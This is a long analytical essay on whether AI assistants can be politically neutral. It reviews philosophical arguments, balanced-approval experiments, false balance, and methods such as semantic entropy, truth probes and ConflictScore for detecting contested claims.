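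Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give the best-known argument on the other side. They ask why an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion if the same announcement by a computer doesn't, since passengers learn the same thing from both for the same reasons. But the airport is responsible for both announcements, so the computer may only be asserting on the airport's behalf, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Applied to chatbots, this would make OpenAI the speaker of whatever ChatGPT writes. Companies are unlikely to welcome that role, and Google has argued in court that ordinary users would not believe that its AI Overviews convey facts.

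*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that making the owner responsible doesn't fit how people talk to chatbots, and prefers to widen the idea of responsibility. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject both proxy assertion and the idea that users are only pretending that the chatbot asserts things. They draw on how assertion develops in people and call what chatbots do "proto-assertion". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that without the right intentions a model's words have no literal meaning. That is hard to accept, because a user who reads "NATO has 32 members" can count the members and find that the answer is right.

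Marsili's position in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* is the most sensible: the answer depends on how one defines assertion, and machines meet some definitions better than others.

The same goes for opinions. If holding an opinion requires beliefs or feelings, a model may hold none. But a sentence can express a value judgement even if nobody holds it, and "NATO provides the best security guarantees in modern history" does so whether it comes from Vondra or from Copilot. An opinion that nobody holds is also harder for readers to assess, because they can't ask whose it is or what that person stands to gain.

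### A library without names on the books

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues describe large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) similarly compares them to writing, print, libraries and internet search. It contrasts seeking the truth with passing on what others have said, which can be done faithfully whether or not what they said is true.

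Even if models can discover some things for themselves, their answers about NATO or Orbán mostly reuse what people have written, so this description fits them better than a comparison with a thermometer or a witness. Libraries aren't neutral either, since someone chooses the books, but each book names its author. *AI as Social Technology* adds a comparison with markets, which may be closer. A market price combines what thousands of buyers and sellers know without showing who knew what.

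*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of testimony. It argues that a model inherits the products of people's testimony without the standing of a witness, and predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source. The EBU's journalists found many answers that read like news reports but omitted the speaker's name or gave the wrong one. In many of those cases, though, the model had the article in its input, so training can't be the whole explanation.

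### The argument that neutrality is impossible

A model that can't be a neutral conduit of knowledge might still treat political views impartially. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

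Anyone who tries to be neutral is already committed to values such as tolerance and civility, so nobody can be neutral between tolerance and intolerance. But an assistant could still be neutral about carbon taxes, just as a football referee is committed to the rules without favouring either team. Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

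**The middle is also a position.** If one party wants a minimum wage of $15 and another wants $9, a wage of $12 is a third proposal, with its own supporters and critics. An assistant that recommends it has taken a side. This doesn't apply to an assistant that describes the proposals without recommending any, although that assistant must still choose what to include and emphasize.

An assistant's inaction usually has some effect, but it doesn't always favour the stronger side. Suppose that a mayor with a large advertising budget faces an unknown challenger, and an assistant refuses all questions about the election. Voters will still see the mayor's advertisements, so the refusal probably helps the mayor. But if the mayor's staff use the assistant to write leaflets and the challenger's staff don't, a refusal to write them hurts the mayor.

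**Training data and raters carry views.** Waight and colleagues support this premise with an experiment in which adding Chinese state media articles to a model's training changed its answers. But the premise shows only that a model will probably lean in some direction. Developers can measure and reduce a lean, and Fisher and colleagues treat removing it completely as an unsolved problem rather than a logical impossibility.

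**A model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a single answer.** Even a fair coin sometimes lands heads seven times out of ten. The average matters to a regulator, but a user who asks a question once sees only the one answer.

**Nobody can verify neutrality.** Consequences are uncertain, and outsiders can't be sure what a developer intended. This is a reason to doubt claims that a model is perfectly neutral, but a model could be neutral even if nobody can prove it. Researchers can also estimate average effects on readers by experiment, as Shu and colleagues did with accounts of the Seattle strike.

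Together, the premises make a good case that an assistant can't be perfectly neutral in every sense at once, but a much weaker case that it can't be neutral in some narrower sense.

### Procedure, aim and effect

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between a state's neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. An assistant would be neutral in procedure if it applied the same rules to everyone, for example by writing a campaign leaflet for either candidate on request. It would be neutral in aim if its developer didn't set out to promote one side, and neutral in effect if its answers didn't change either side's support.

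Rawls thought neutrality of effect was "undoubtedly impossible", as Dai and Xiao (2025) note in *Embracing Contradiction*. Schools, for instance, inevitably influence which ways of life flourish. For an assistant, neutrality of effect is often undesirable too. If a mayor claims that burglary fell last year and the police records show a rise, a truthful answer will help the mayor's opponent. The assistant can still be neutral in procedure and aim, as long as it would correct a false claim by the opponent in the same way.

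Joseph Raz, another political philosopher, added that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A developer who can't remove every lean can still reduce a large one. But comparing degrees of neutrality requires a scale, and different scales can rank the same answer differently. For example, a refusal whose wording favours nobody may still favour the mayor in its effect.

Dai and Xiao think developers should keep such conflicting measures instead of choosing one. They compare neutrality to intelligence, which no single test fully captures, and warn that a model trained to do well on one score will learn to exploit it. This is good advice for evaluating a model but helps less with writing an answer, because the user gets only one text even when the measures disagree.

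### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues take up Raz's idea and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems on the market.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need, such as what their rights are |
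| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering directly | Can confuse users or hint at an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Makes answers long and can make weak views look strong |
| Output transparency | Labelling an answer as biased | Leaves the bias in place |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving everyone the same treatment, whoever they are | Rules out useful personalisation |
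| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Can reinforce what users already think |
| System transparency | Publishing a system's known biases | Users may be swayed anyway |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Users may get contradictory answers, some from unsafe systems |

Avoiding an opinion is harder than it looks. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, an assistant might reply that the current share is 30%. This could be true, but a reader may take it as an endorsement of 30%.

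Disclosure, which covers both kinds of transparency, lets a developer be honest about a lean it can't remove. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" listing a system's leanings on economic and social issues and where they come from. However, they cite evidence that models can influence people who know about the bias. A label also can't be more accurate than the test behind it, and a lean can vary by issue, country and language.

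Fisher and colleagues also rate each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest with four, but an assistant could achieve it by giving everyone the same slanted answer. Uniform neutrality also contradicts reflective neutrality, since an assistant can't both ignore a user's politics and match them. Calling both neutrality stretches the word a long way, especially as telling people what they want to hear is usually called flattery.

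### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray's alternative leaves the verdict to the people who disagree. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, set out the idea formally. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that an answer y gets from the two sides of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier, P, with the smallest gap:

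y* = arg min over y in P of |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose that two camps disagree about rent control and researchers test three answers:

| Answer | Approval in camp 1 | Approval in camp 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

If the camps are the same size, A and B each please 65% of people. The rule chooses B because B pleases both camps equally. C also pleases them equally, but both camps like B better, so C isn't on the frontier. Requiring the answer to be on the frontier prevents a developer from achieving equality by making an answer worse for everyone.

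The rule can also reject an answer that a developer might reasonably prefer. If researchers found an answer D with 75% approval in camp 1 and 64% in camp 2, the rule would still choose B, giving up ten points in camp 1 to gain one point in camp 2.

One advantage of this method is that it doesn't need high approval, only the highest level that both sides share (Stray, 2025, *Politically Neutral AI*). This helps because people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

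To test the idea, Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from real Reddit posts. Five models answered them normally, and GPT 5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and a balanced version with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants said how far they agreed with "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted their replies to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree):

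| Answer | Average from the conservative side | Average from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The rule selected the balanced answer on 60% of the issues, far more often than any other. Grok's normal answers resemble answer C in that the two sides liked them about equally but both preferred the balanced version. Normal answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were more popular with liberals.

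On every issue, at least one answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, which is generous, because 0.5 is the middle of the scale and 0.75 is plain agreement. Still, the results show that people who disagree about a policy can find the same answer acceptable. Each side's approval of the balanced answers was, on average, less than 10% lower than its approval of answers that took its own side. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion.

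More troublingly, people on average rated an answer that argued only for their own side at least as fair as the balanced one. So a developer can't find out whether an answer is one-sided by asking only the people it favours, which is a good reason to require approval from both sides.

### False balance

The main objection to pluralism and to maximum equal approval is that they can produce false balance by giving badly supported views equal standing. There is a precedent in American broadcasting, where from 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics, and this kind of neutrality also risks giving fringe views equal airtime.

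Models can make the same mistake. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed different viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6%. Both models are old, and the answers were labelled by GPT-4o, whose labels matched human judgement only about three quarters of the time. But an answer that offers two sides on whether slavery is wrong would overstate how much people disagree about it.

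Maximum equal approval can even reward false balance. Suppose the mayor's supporters refuse to believe the police records showing a rise in burglary. An answer that reports the rise might get 90% approval from the opposition and 40% from the mayor's supporters. A vaguer answer, that "the figures are disputed", might get 60% from each. Both answers are on the frontier, and the rule would choose the vague one.

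Stray and colleagues reply that their rule applies to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. This would exclude the burglary case, but many political questions involve both fact and value. Stray's earlier proposal included a test on factual questions with a well-established answer, but the published study did not run it.

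They also expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so that a deceptive answer would lose approval. That may work when readers can spot the deception. But in the burglary example, the mayor's supporters object to the accurate answer, which lowers its approval instead. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an empirical question whether the rule promotes true beliefs.

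Another reply concerns fringe views. An answer can't include every position, so Stray and colleagues suggest including those that enough people hold. If there is room for four, a like-minded quarter of the population would be entitled to one. This keeps out cranks with few followers, but it makes popularity the test, and a quarter of the population can be wrong about a matter of fact. Stray and colleagues answer that excluding a large group is dangerous too, because people shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. That is a good reason to report what the group believes, but not to present the belief as well supported.

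Critics can also object that equal treatment preserves inequality when one side is much more powerful, much as Fisher and colleagues argue about inaction. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group the same weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. This reply works better for small groups than for large groups with little power, because the rule gives them no extra weight for their size.

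Fisher and colleagues have a simpler defence, because their pluralism covers only "reasonable" viewpoints. The word comes from Rawls, who deliberately left it vague, so someone still has to decide which views qualify. Fisher and colleagues admit that the decision tree they propose for choosing a method does not easily handle questions such as "Is climate change caused by human activity?"

The best way to reduce false balance is to divide a question into its parts before balancing anything. An answer about a carbon tax can state as fact that carbon dioxide warms the planet, give economists' estimates of the tax's effect with their sources, and present both sides on how much people today should pay to protect people in the future. One participant in Stray's study complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". That complaint is a political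 opinion, since the dispute over vouchers is largely about values, but it would be justified if the answer had balanced whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. A balancing rule would treat both cases the same, so a model has to separate settled claims from disputed ones before applying it.

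## Can a model's own uncertainty show that a claim is contested?

An assistant that states settled claims as fact and gives both sides of disputed ones must first tell the two apart. An easy way might be to use the model's own uncertainty, which researchers already measure to catch invented answers. This could work because pretraining makes a model's probabilities resemble its training text. If half the writers who mention a tax call it fair and half call it unfair, the model should give both words a similar probability.

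However, a model can be unsure about something that nobody disputes, and sure about something that people have argued over for centuries:

| | Informed people agree | Informed people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sure | The capital of France | Whether abortion is wrong (the model may be sure that people disagree, and describe the dispute the same way every time) |
| The model is unsure | An obscure person's year of birth | Who broke the ceasefire in a little-reported war |

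An assistant that treated its own uncertainty as a sign of controversy would present a year of birth it was unsure of as disputed, and would miss the dispute over abortion. A model can also be confident because its training text is one-sided. If most of its text in some language comes from state media, it may repeat the government's side of a dispute without expressing doubt.

### Asking for a confidence score

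The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two small models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models judged whether texts were sarcastic, offensive or positive, and three to six people had already labelled each text. If four of five people called a post offensive, the ideal reply was "offensive" with 80% confidence.

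Without special training, the correlation between the models' replies and the human split ranged from 0.20 to 0.66, depending on the model and task. Training on the actual splits raised it to between 0.70 and 0.79. But picking the majority label also raises a model's score on this measure, even if the model has no information about how close the vote was. Models trained only on majority labels already reached 0.47 to 0.73.

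The training also helped little on new tasks. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen on one task and tested it on another, the correlation was between 0.04 lower and 0.02 higher than without training, although the confidence scores moved closer to the human split on average.

A single number also can't show whether a model has no idea or has strong reasons on both sides. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026), four models gave separate truth and falsity scores to the claim that a lie told to save an innocent person is both morally right and morally wrong. They tended to rate it both fairly true (0.6 to 1.0) and fairly false (0.4 to 0.7). Separate scores might reveal a conflict that a single number hides. But this claim contradicts itself, so the models may have been reacting to the contradiction instead of the moral dilemma.

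### Asking the same question ten times

Another method is to ask a question repeatedly and see how much the answers vary. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2023, called semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect invented answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question from the model.
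2. Group the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" belong together because, as answers to the question, each implies the other.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, p_k is the share of answers in group k, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If ten answers split five to five, H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. Some invented results show what the measure can miss:

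| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Ten say Paris | 0 bits |
| When was this obscure poet born? | Ten different years | 3.3 bits |
| Name one princess in *Frozen*. | Five say Elsa, five say Anna | 1 bit |
| Is abortion wrong? Answer yes or no. | Five say yes, five say no | 1 bit |
| Is abortion wrong? | Ten near-identical paragraphs giving both sides | 0 bits |

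If the model answers a question about abortion with a balanced paragraph every time, the issue looks as settled as the capital of France. Requiring a yes or no answer reveals the dispute in this example, but the *Frozen* question also scores 1 bit, even though nobody disputes that Elsa and Anna are both princesses.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this problem. They measure a model's error by comparing its probabilities, p, with the true distribution of correct answers, p*:

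error = Σ p*(y) log (p*(y) / p(y))

Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers. If both are equally good, p* is also an even split and the error is 0. If only one is correct, the error is log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The model's answers look the same in both cases, so how often each answer appears is not enough to determine whether the model is ignorant or the question has two good answers.

Tomov and colleagues also tested this on six models. The scores below are the chance that a method gives the higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions the model has the larger error on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

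| Method | Questions with one correct answer | Questions that can have several |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.67 |
| Reading the model's internal activity | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 |
| Comparing three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.60 |

A question can have several correct answers without being contested. For example, one of the questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. But if these methods can't distinguish a model's ignorance from a question with several correct answers, they are unlikely to identify controversy.

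The proof does not rule out using the content of the answers, which contains more information than their frequencies. Someone who reads ten different birth years and ten conflicting verdicts on rent control can easily see the difference. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a second model read the answers and judge whether the question was unclear or the first model lacked knowledge. A developer could add "people disagree about this" as a third option.

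Low entropy can also mislead. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer with apparent confidence. A model asked ten times whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator could use the same definition of "dictator" each time and never reveal that the answer depends on that definition.

A consistent answer can also change under pressure. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took factual questions that small models had answered correctly in two wordings, then insisted on a false answer for up to four turns. Individual models gave in on 52% to 96% of the questions.

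### Looking for a "truth direction"

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on that activity, as Asghari and Nenno did to detect political frames. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) review the early work on truth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that separated true statements from false ones, but in 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Also in 2024, Marks and Tegmark presented evidence that a single direction in a model's activity separates true statements from false ones across topics.

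The probe that Poulis and colleagues use takes the activity h at the full stop ending a statement, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. It then calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h))

Training on labelled examples, such as "The city of Paris is in France", sets the weights w, which are the truth direction. The further a statement's activity lies along this direction, the more likely the probe is to classify the statement as true. Probes trained on such sentences in the model's early layers gave negated sentences the opposite of the correct label, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem.

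The method now works well for plain facts. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a truth direction that ranked true statements above false ones 94% to 100% of the time, depending on which of 15 models was tested.

A probe trained only on true and false statements has not been trained to place contested claims halfway between the two. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on statements that were true, false or neither, and showed that a standard probe labelled the "neither" statements true or false.

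A direction learned from geography may not apply to moral claims. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examines several kinds of truth, including ethical truth. According to Poulis and colleagues, it finds that the type of truth limits how far a probe generalises. Its ethical examples are short, everyday cases, so little can be inferred from them about abortion. Probes can also distinguish moral text from neutral text, according to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026). That could help an assistant recognise opinions, but "Torturing a child is wrong" and "Eating meat is wrong" are both moral claims, and only the second is widely disputed.

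It is also unclear what truth probes detect. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that they probably pick up a mixture of what is true and what people widely accept, since models learn from human writing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that, in a model's activity, falsehoods people believed in a past era differed from other falsehoods along a direction almost unrelated to the truth direction. If models represent "widely believed" separately from "true", as this suggests, they may also represent "disputed", and researchers could train a probe for that on claims where they know how people are divided.

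*Persona Perspectives* (2026) trains truth probes on uncontroversial statements and then applies them to 360 controversial ones, on topics such as climate change and election integrity, while the model plays a liberal or a conservative. The hypothesis is that "massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" will register as true for one persona and untrue for the other. Such a shift could signal controversy, because the result for an uncontested claim, such as the location of Paris, should not depend on the persona. But it would also flag claims that the evidence settles but one party rejects, and it would miss disputes that don't follow party lines, such as whether a painting is a forgery.

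### Comparing models with people who disagree

The most direct tests compare a model's uncertainty with how people split on the same questions. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used 38 opinion questions from Pew surveys, each with more than 5,000 respondents. They compared the entropy of people's answers with several measures of uncertainty in small Llama and Mistral models. A combination of five measures correlated at about 0.5 with human disagreement on questions held back for testing. The result is encouraging, but each test used only about 13 questions.

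The result looks weaker in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 30 models. On 8,724 opinion questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, the models' uncertainty matched people's only very weakly. Even these questions involve little controversy. For example, one asks for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach, and people who answer "umbrella" aren't disagreeing with those who answer "sunscreen".

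The models' uncertainty matched people's more closely on multiple-choice general knowledge questions, where people mostly differ because some of them don't know the answer. A model's uncertainty about these questions reflects their difficulty and isn't evidence that the answers are contested. When the models wrote their own answers, the match almost disappeared, although the researchers then had to measure people's uncertainty by how long they took to respond.

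A model's internal activity may contain more information about human disagreement than its answers do. On the multiple-choice knowledge questions, a probe of Gemma 2 9B predicted human disagreement with a correlation of about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for measures based on the model's output.

Studies of other kinds of judgement have had modest results. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), a study of the values people express in interviews, the best model's uncertainty correlated with disagreement among experts at 0.457. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found weak or no correlation between the spread of a model's ratings and the spread of people's. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) found that semantic entropy moderately predicted disagreement among graders. In one of its examples, though, the graders disagreed but the entropy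 was zero because the model gave the same reasoning every time.

The most promising early result came from moral dilemmas. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) reports that the entropy of a model trained on human values helped predict which of 1,367 scenarios were morally ambiguous. The uncertainty of general-purpose models was a less dependable sign of ambiguity. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), most of the 28 models were uncertain about ambiguous scenarios, but GPT-4 and several other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually had a clear preference. Models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also expressed indecision far less often than people did.

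None of these studies is a good test of whether uncertainty can identify contested claims. A good one would pair claims that credible sources dispute with settled claims that are equally obscure, and check whether the model's uncertainty separates them. Without that matching, a model could score well just by being unsure about rare topics.

Comparing different models may reveal contested claims better than questioning one model repeatedly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more about texts that human coders also disagreed about. But models trained on similar text can miss the same disputes, so an assistant may do better to look for disagreement in documents.

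### Do hedges match the model's uncertainty?

Readers don't see entropies or probes, but they do see hedges. Yona and colleagues proposed a way to score these in 2024, which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) largely adopts. For each claim in an answer, the score compares how certain the wording sounds with how confident the model is, which researchers can estimate from repeated answers:

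faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. If it states one of them without hedging, its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is about 0.33, so its faithfulness is about 0.33. Writing "possibly 3 July" would raise its faithfulness.

Models' hedges often fail this kind of test. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites Yona and colleagues' finding that hedges do not reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. Training can make them match it better, either with examples of well-hedged answers, as in the 2025 paper, or with rewards, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). Readers may still misjudge how confident the model is. Moore, Watson and colleagues suggest that a model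 might say it is "mostly certain" at 60% confidence, while a reader takes the phrase to mean about 90%.

Training a text predictor to be an assistant, which usually includes preference training, seems to make its uncertainty less informative. In the study of 30 models, Moore and colleagues found that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, the tuned versions' uncertainty predicted human disagreement and the models' own errors less well than the untuned versions' did. Some measures improved when the models wrote free-form answers.

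Tomov and colleagues' results are also mixed. On questions with one correct answer, the score for semantic entropy fell after tuning from 0.91 to 0.76 in Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 in Qwen 2.5 14B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes of internal activity improved in all three, so tuning may make a model's uncertainty harder to detect in its answers without removing it. These comparisons cover the whole tuning process, so they can't isolate the effect of preference training. *The Polite Liar* argues that judges reward confident answers, which is compatible with these results. If that is the cause, developers could reward accurate hedges instead.

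Readers could not tell from a model's hedges that a claim is contested, even if the hedges matched the model's uncertainty perfectly. "Abortion may be wrong" sounds like the model's own doubt, while "People disagree about whether abortion is wrong" is accurate and has no hedge. Readers of Copilot's sentence about NATO needed to know that the opinion was Alexandr Vondra's, and adding "may" would only have made it sound like an uncertain fact.

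## Can a model find contested claims by comparing sources and viewpoints?

An assistant that searches the web usually has several documents in its input when it writes an answer. A program could compare these documents to detect contradictions between them, regardless of how confident the model is.

The usual accuracy scores can't detect disagreement between sources. FActScore, a widely used tool from 2023, splits an answer into separate claims and calculates the share that the documents support. It treats all the documents as a single body of evidence, so a claim passes if one document supports it, even if nine others contradict it.

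*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from September 2025 in which Perplexity was asked "Should we all get vaccinated?" and replied, "Yes, it is strongly recommended that everyone gets vaccinated." Some of the documents it had retrieved listed exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. A score like FActScore would still count the sentence as correct, because other documents supported it.

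### How ConflictScore works

ConflictScore, the alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, has three steps. A model splits the answer into claims. It then compares each claim with one document at a time and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Finally, a program calculates two scores, and for both of them lower is better:

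count = claims in conflict / all claims

ratio = average over all claims of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

Here |D⁺| is the number of documents that support a claim and |D⁻| is the number that contradict it. Liu and colleagues' own illustration is an answer with six claims, four of them in conflict, which has a count of 0.67 and a ratio of 0.38. These invented labels for an answer about rent control produce the same scores:

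| Claim in the answer | Documents supporting it | Documents contradicting it | Share contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control limits how fast rents can rise. | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Several large cities have it. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| It reduces the building of new homes. | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| It leads landlords to skimp on repairs. | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| It is unfair to landlords. | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| It mainly helps poorer tenants. | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

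The count is 4/6, or 0.67. The shares in the last column add up to 2.25, and dividing by six gives a ratio of 0.375. FActScore would give this answer a perfect 1, because every claim has at least one supporting document.

The ratio mostly reflects how far the answer goes against its documents, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a claim is hotly disputed. A claim on which the documents split evenly adds 0.5, while one that nine documents contradict and one supports adds 0.9. A claim that every document contradicts isn't in conflict and is left out of the count, so a tester also needs an ordinary accuracy score.

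To reward careful wording, ConflictScore counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of the claim. Documents that recommend vaccination and documents that list exceptions would therefore both count as supporting the claim "Most people should get vaccinated, but some people with severe allergies should not."

### How well does it detect conflicts?

Liu and colleagues tested the detection step on ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims with documents that they assembled from existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the F1 score was 0.94, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well. However, most of the 1,280 conflicts in the collection are not disputes between people:

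| Why the documents conflict | Example | Conflicts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers planted false passages | When was the University of Warsaw established? | 634 | 0.92–0.95 |
| The question is ambiguous | What is the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin? | 291 | 0.91 |
| People disagree | Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique? | 355 | 0.95 |

The score of 0.95 on real disagreements is only 0.05 higher than a program would get by answering "conflict" every time, because 355 of the 434 cases in that part of the test are conflicts. On the 79 cases without a conflict, Gemini was right 84% of the time and Claude Haiku 71%. An assistant that relied on these labels would sometimes report a dispute where the answer key has none.

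In the other parts of the test, the cases without a conflict are easy because each consists of a claim, a document that supports it and two random documents about something else. Documents that discuss the same topic and agree would be a harder test.

Liu and colleagues also examined 50 of the errors. They attributed 28 to the answer key and another 11 to documents that contradict themselves. One such document was an article on whether cats understand human emotions, which presented experts on both sides and ended by denying that cats can read minds. ConflictScore has to give such an article a single label. If an assistant found only balanced articles like this one, they could all get the same label, which would make a real dispute look settled.

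### When a careful answer scores badly

For a test of writing, Liu and colleagues took 100 of the disputed questions, gave three models the conflicting passages and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. They repeated the test with a brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives, and again with detailed rules that included attributing information and noting conflicts. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict:

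| Model | No instruction about conflict | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were in conflict, whatever the instructions. The models may have ignored the instructions, or the score may be flawed. Suppose a report states that Alexandr Vondra praises NATO's security guarantees while a critic calls them worthless. The splitting step may turn this into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. The score then gets worse, even though the report makes clear who holds each opinion. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened with the detailed rules, but they did not test it.

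This is a serious flaw in a score for contested claims, since attribution is usually the best way to handle them. A tester could keep "Vondra says" attached to the claim, so that only a document denying he said it would contradict it. Without that change, the table is weak evidence of how well the models handled the disagreements.

Conflict detection may be more useful for prompting a model to reconsider its answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model answered from ten Google results, ConflictScore checked the answer, and the model answered again with the conflicts pointed out. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points for three other models. Almost half of Gemini's gain also appeared when the researchers merely instructed it to pay attention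 to the evidence, without pointing out any conflicts.

On the questions where ConflictScore found conflicts, Gemini's second attempt corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one failure that Liu and colleagues describe, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore. It then changed its answer because several documents included the claim that chewing it is illegal too.

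ConflictScore gives those documents the same weight as the text of the law. When Liu and colleagues had a model rate the trustworthiness of the documents first, accuracy for one model rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that detects contradictory documents with 90.8% accuracy, estimates each source's credibility and then resolves the conflict. That could help with Singapore's law on gum, but it would be the wrong way to decide whether rent control is unfair, because no source is credible enough to settle a question of value.

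### Do answers cover the viewpoints people hold?

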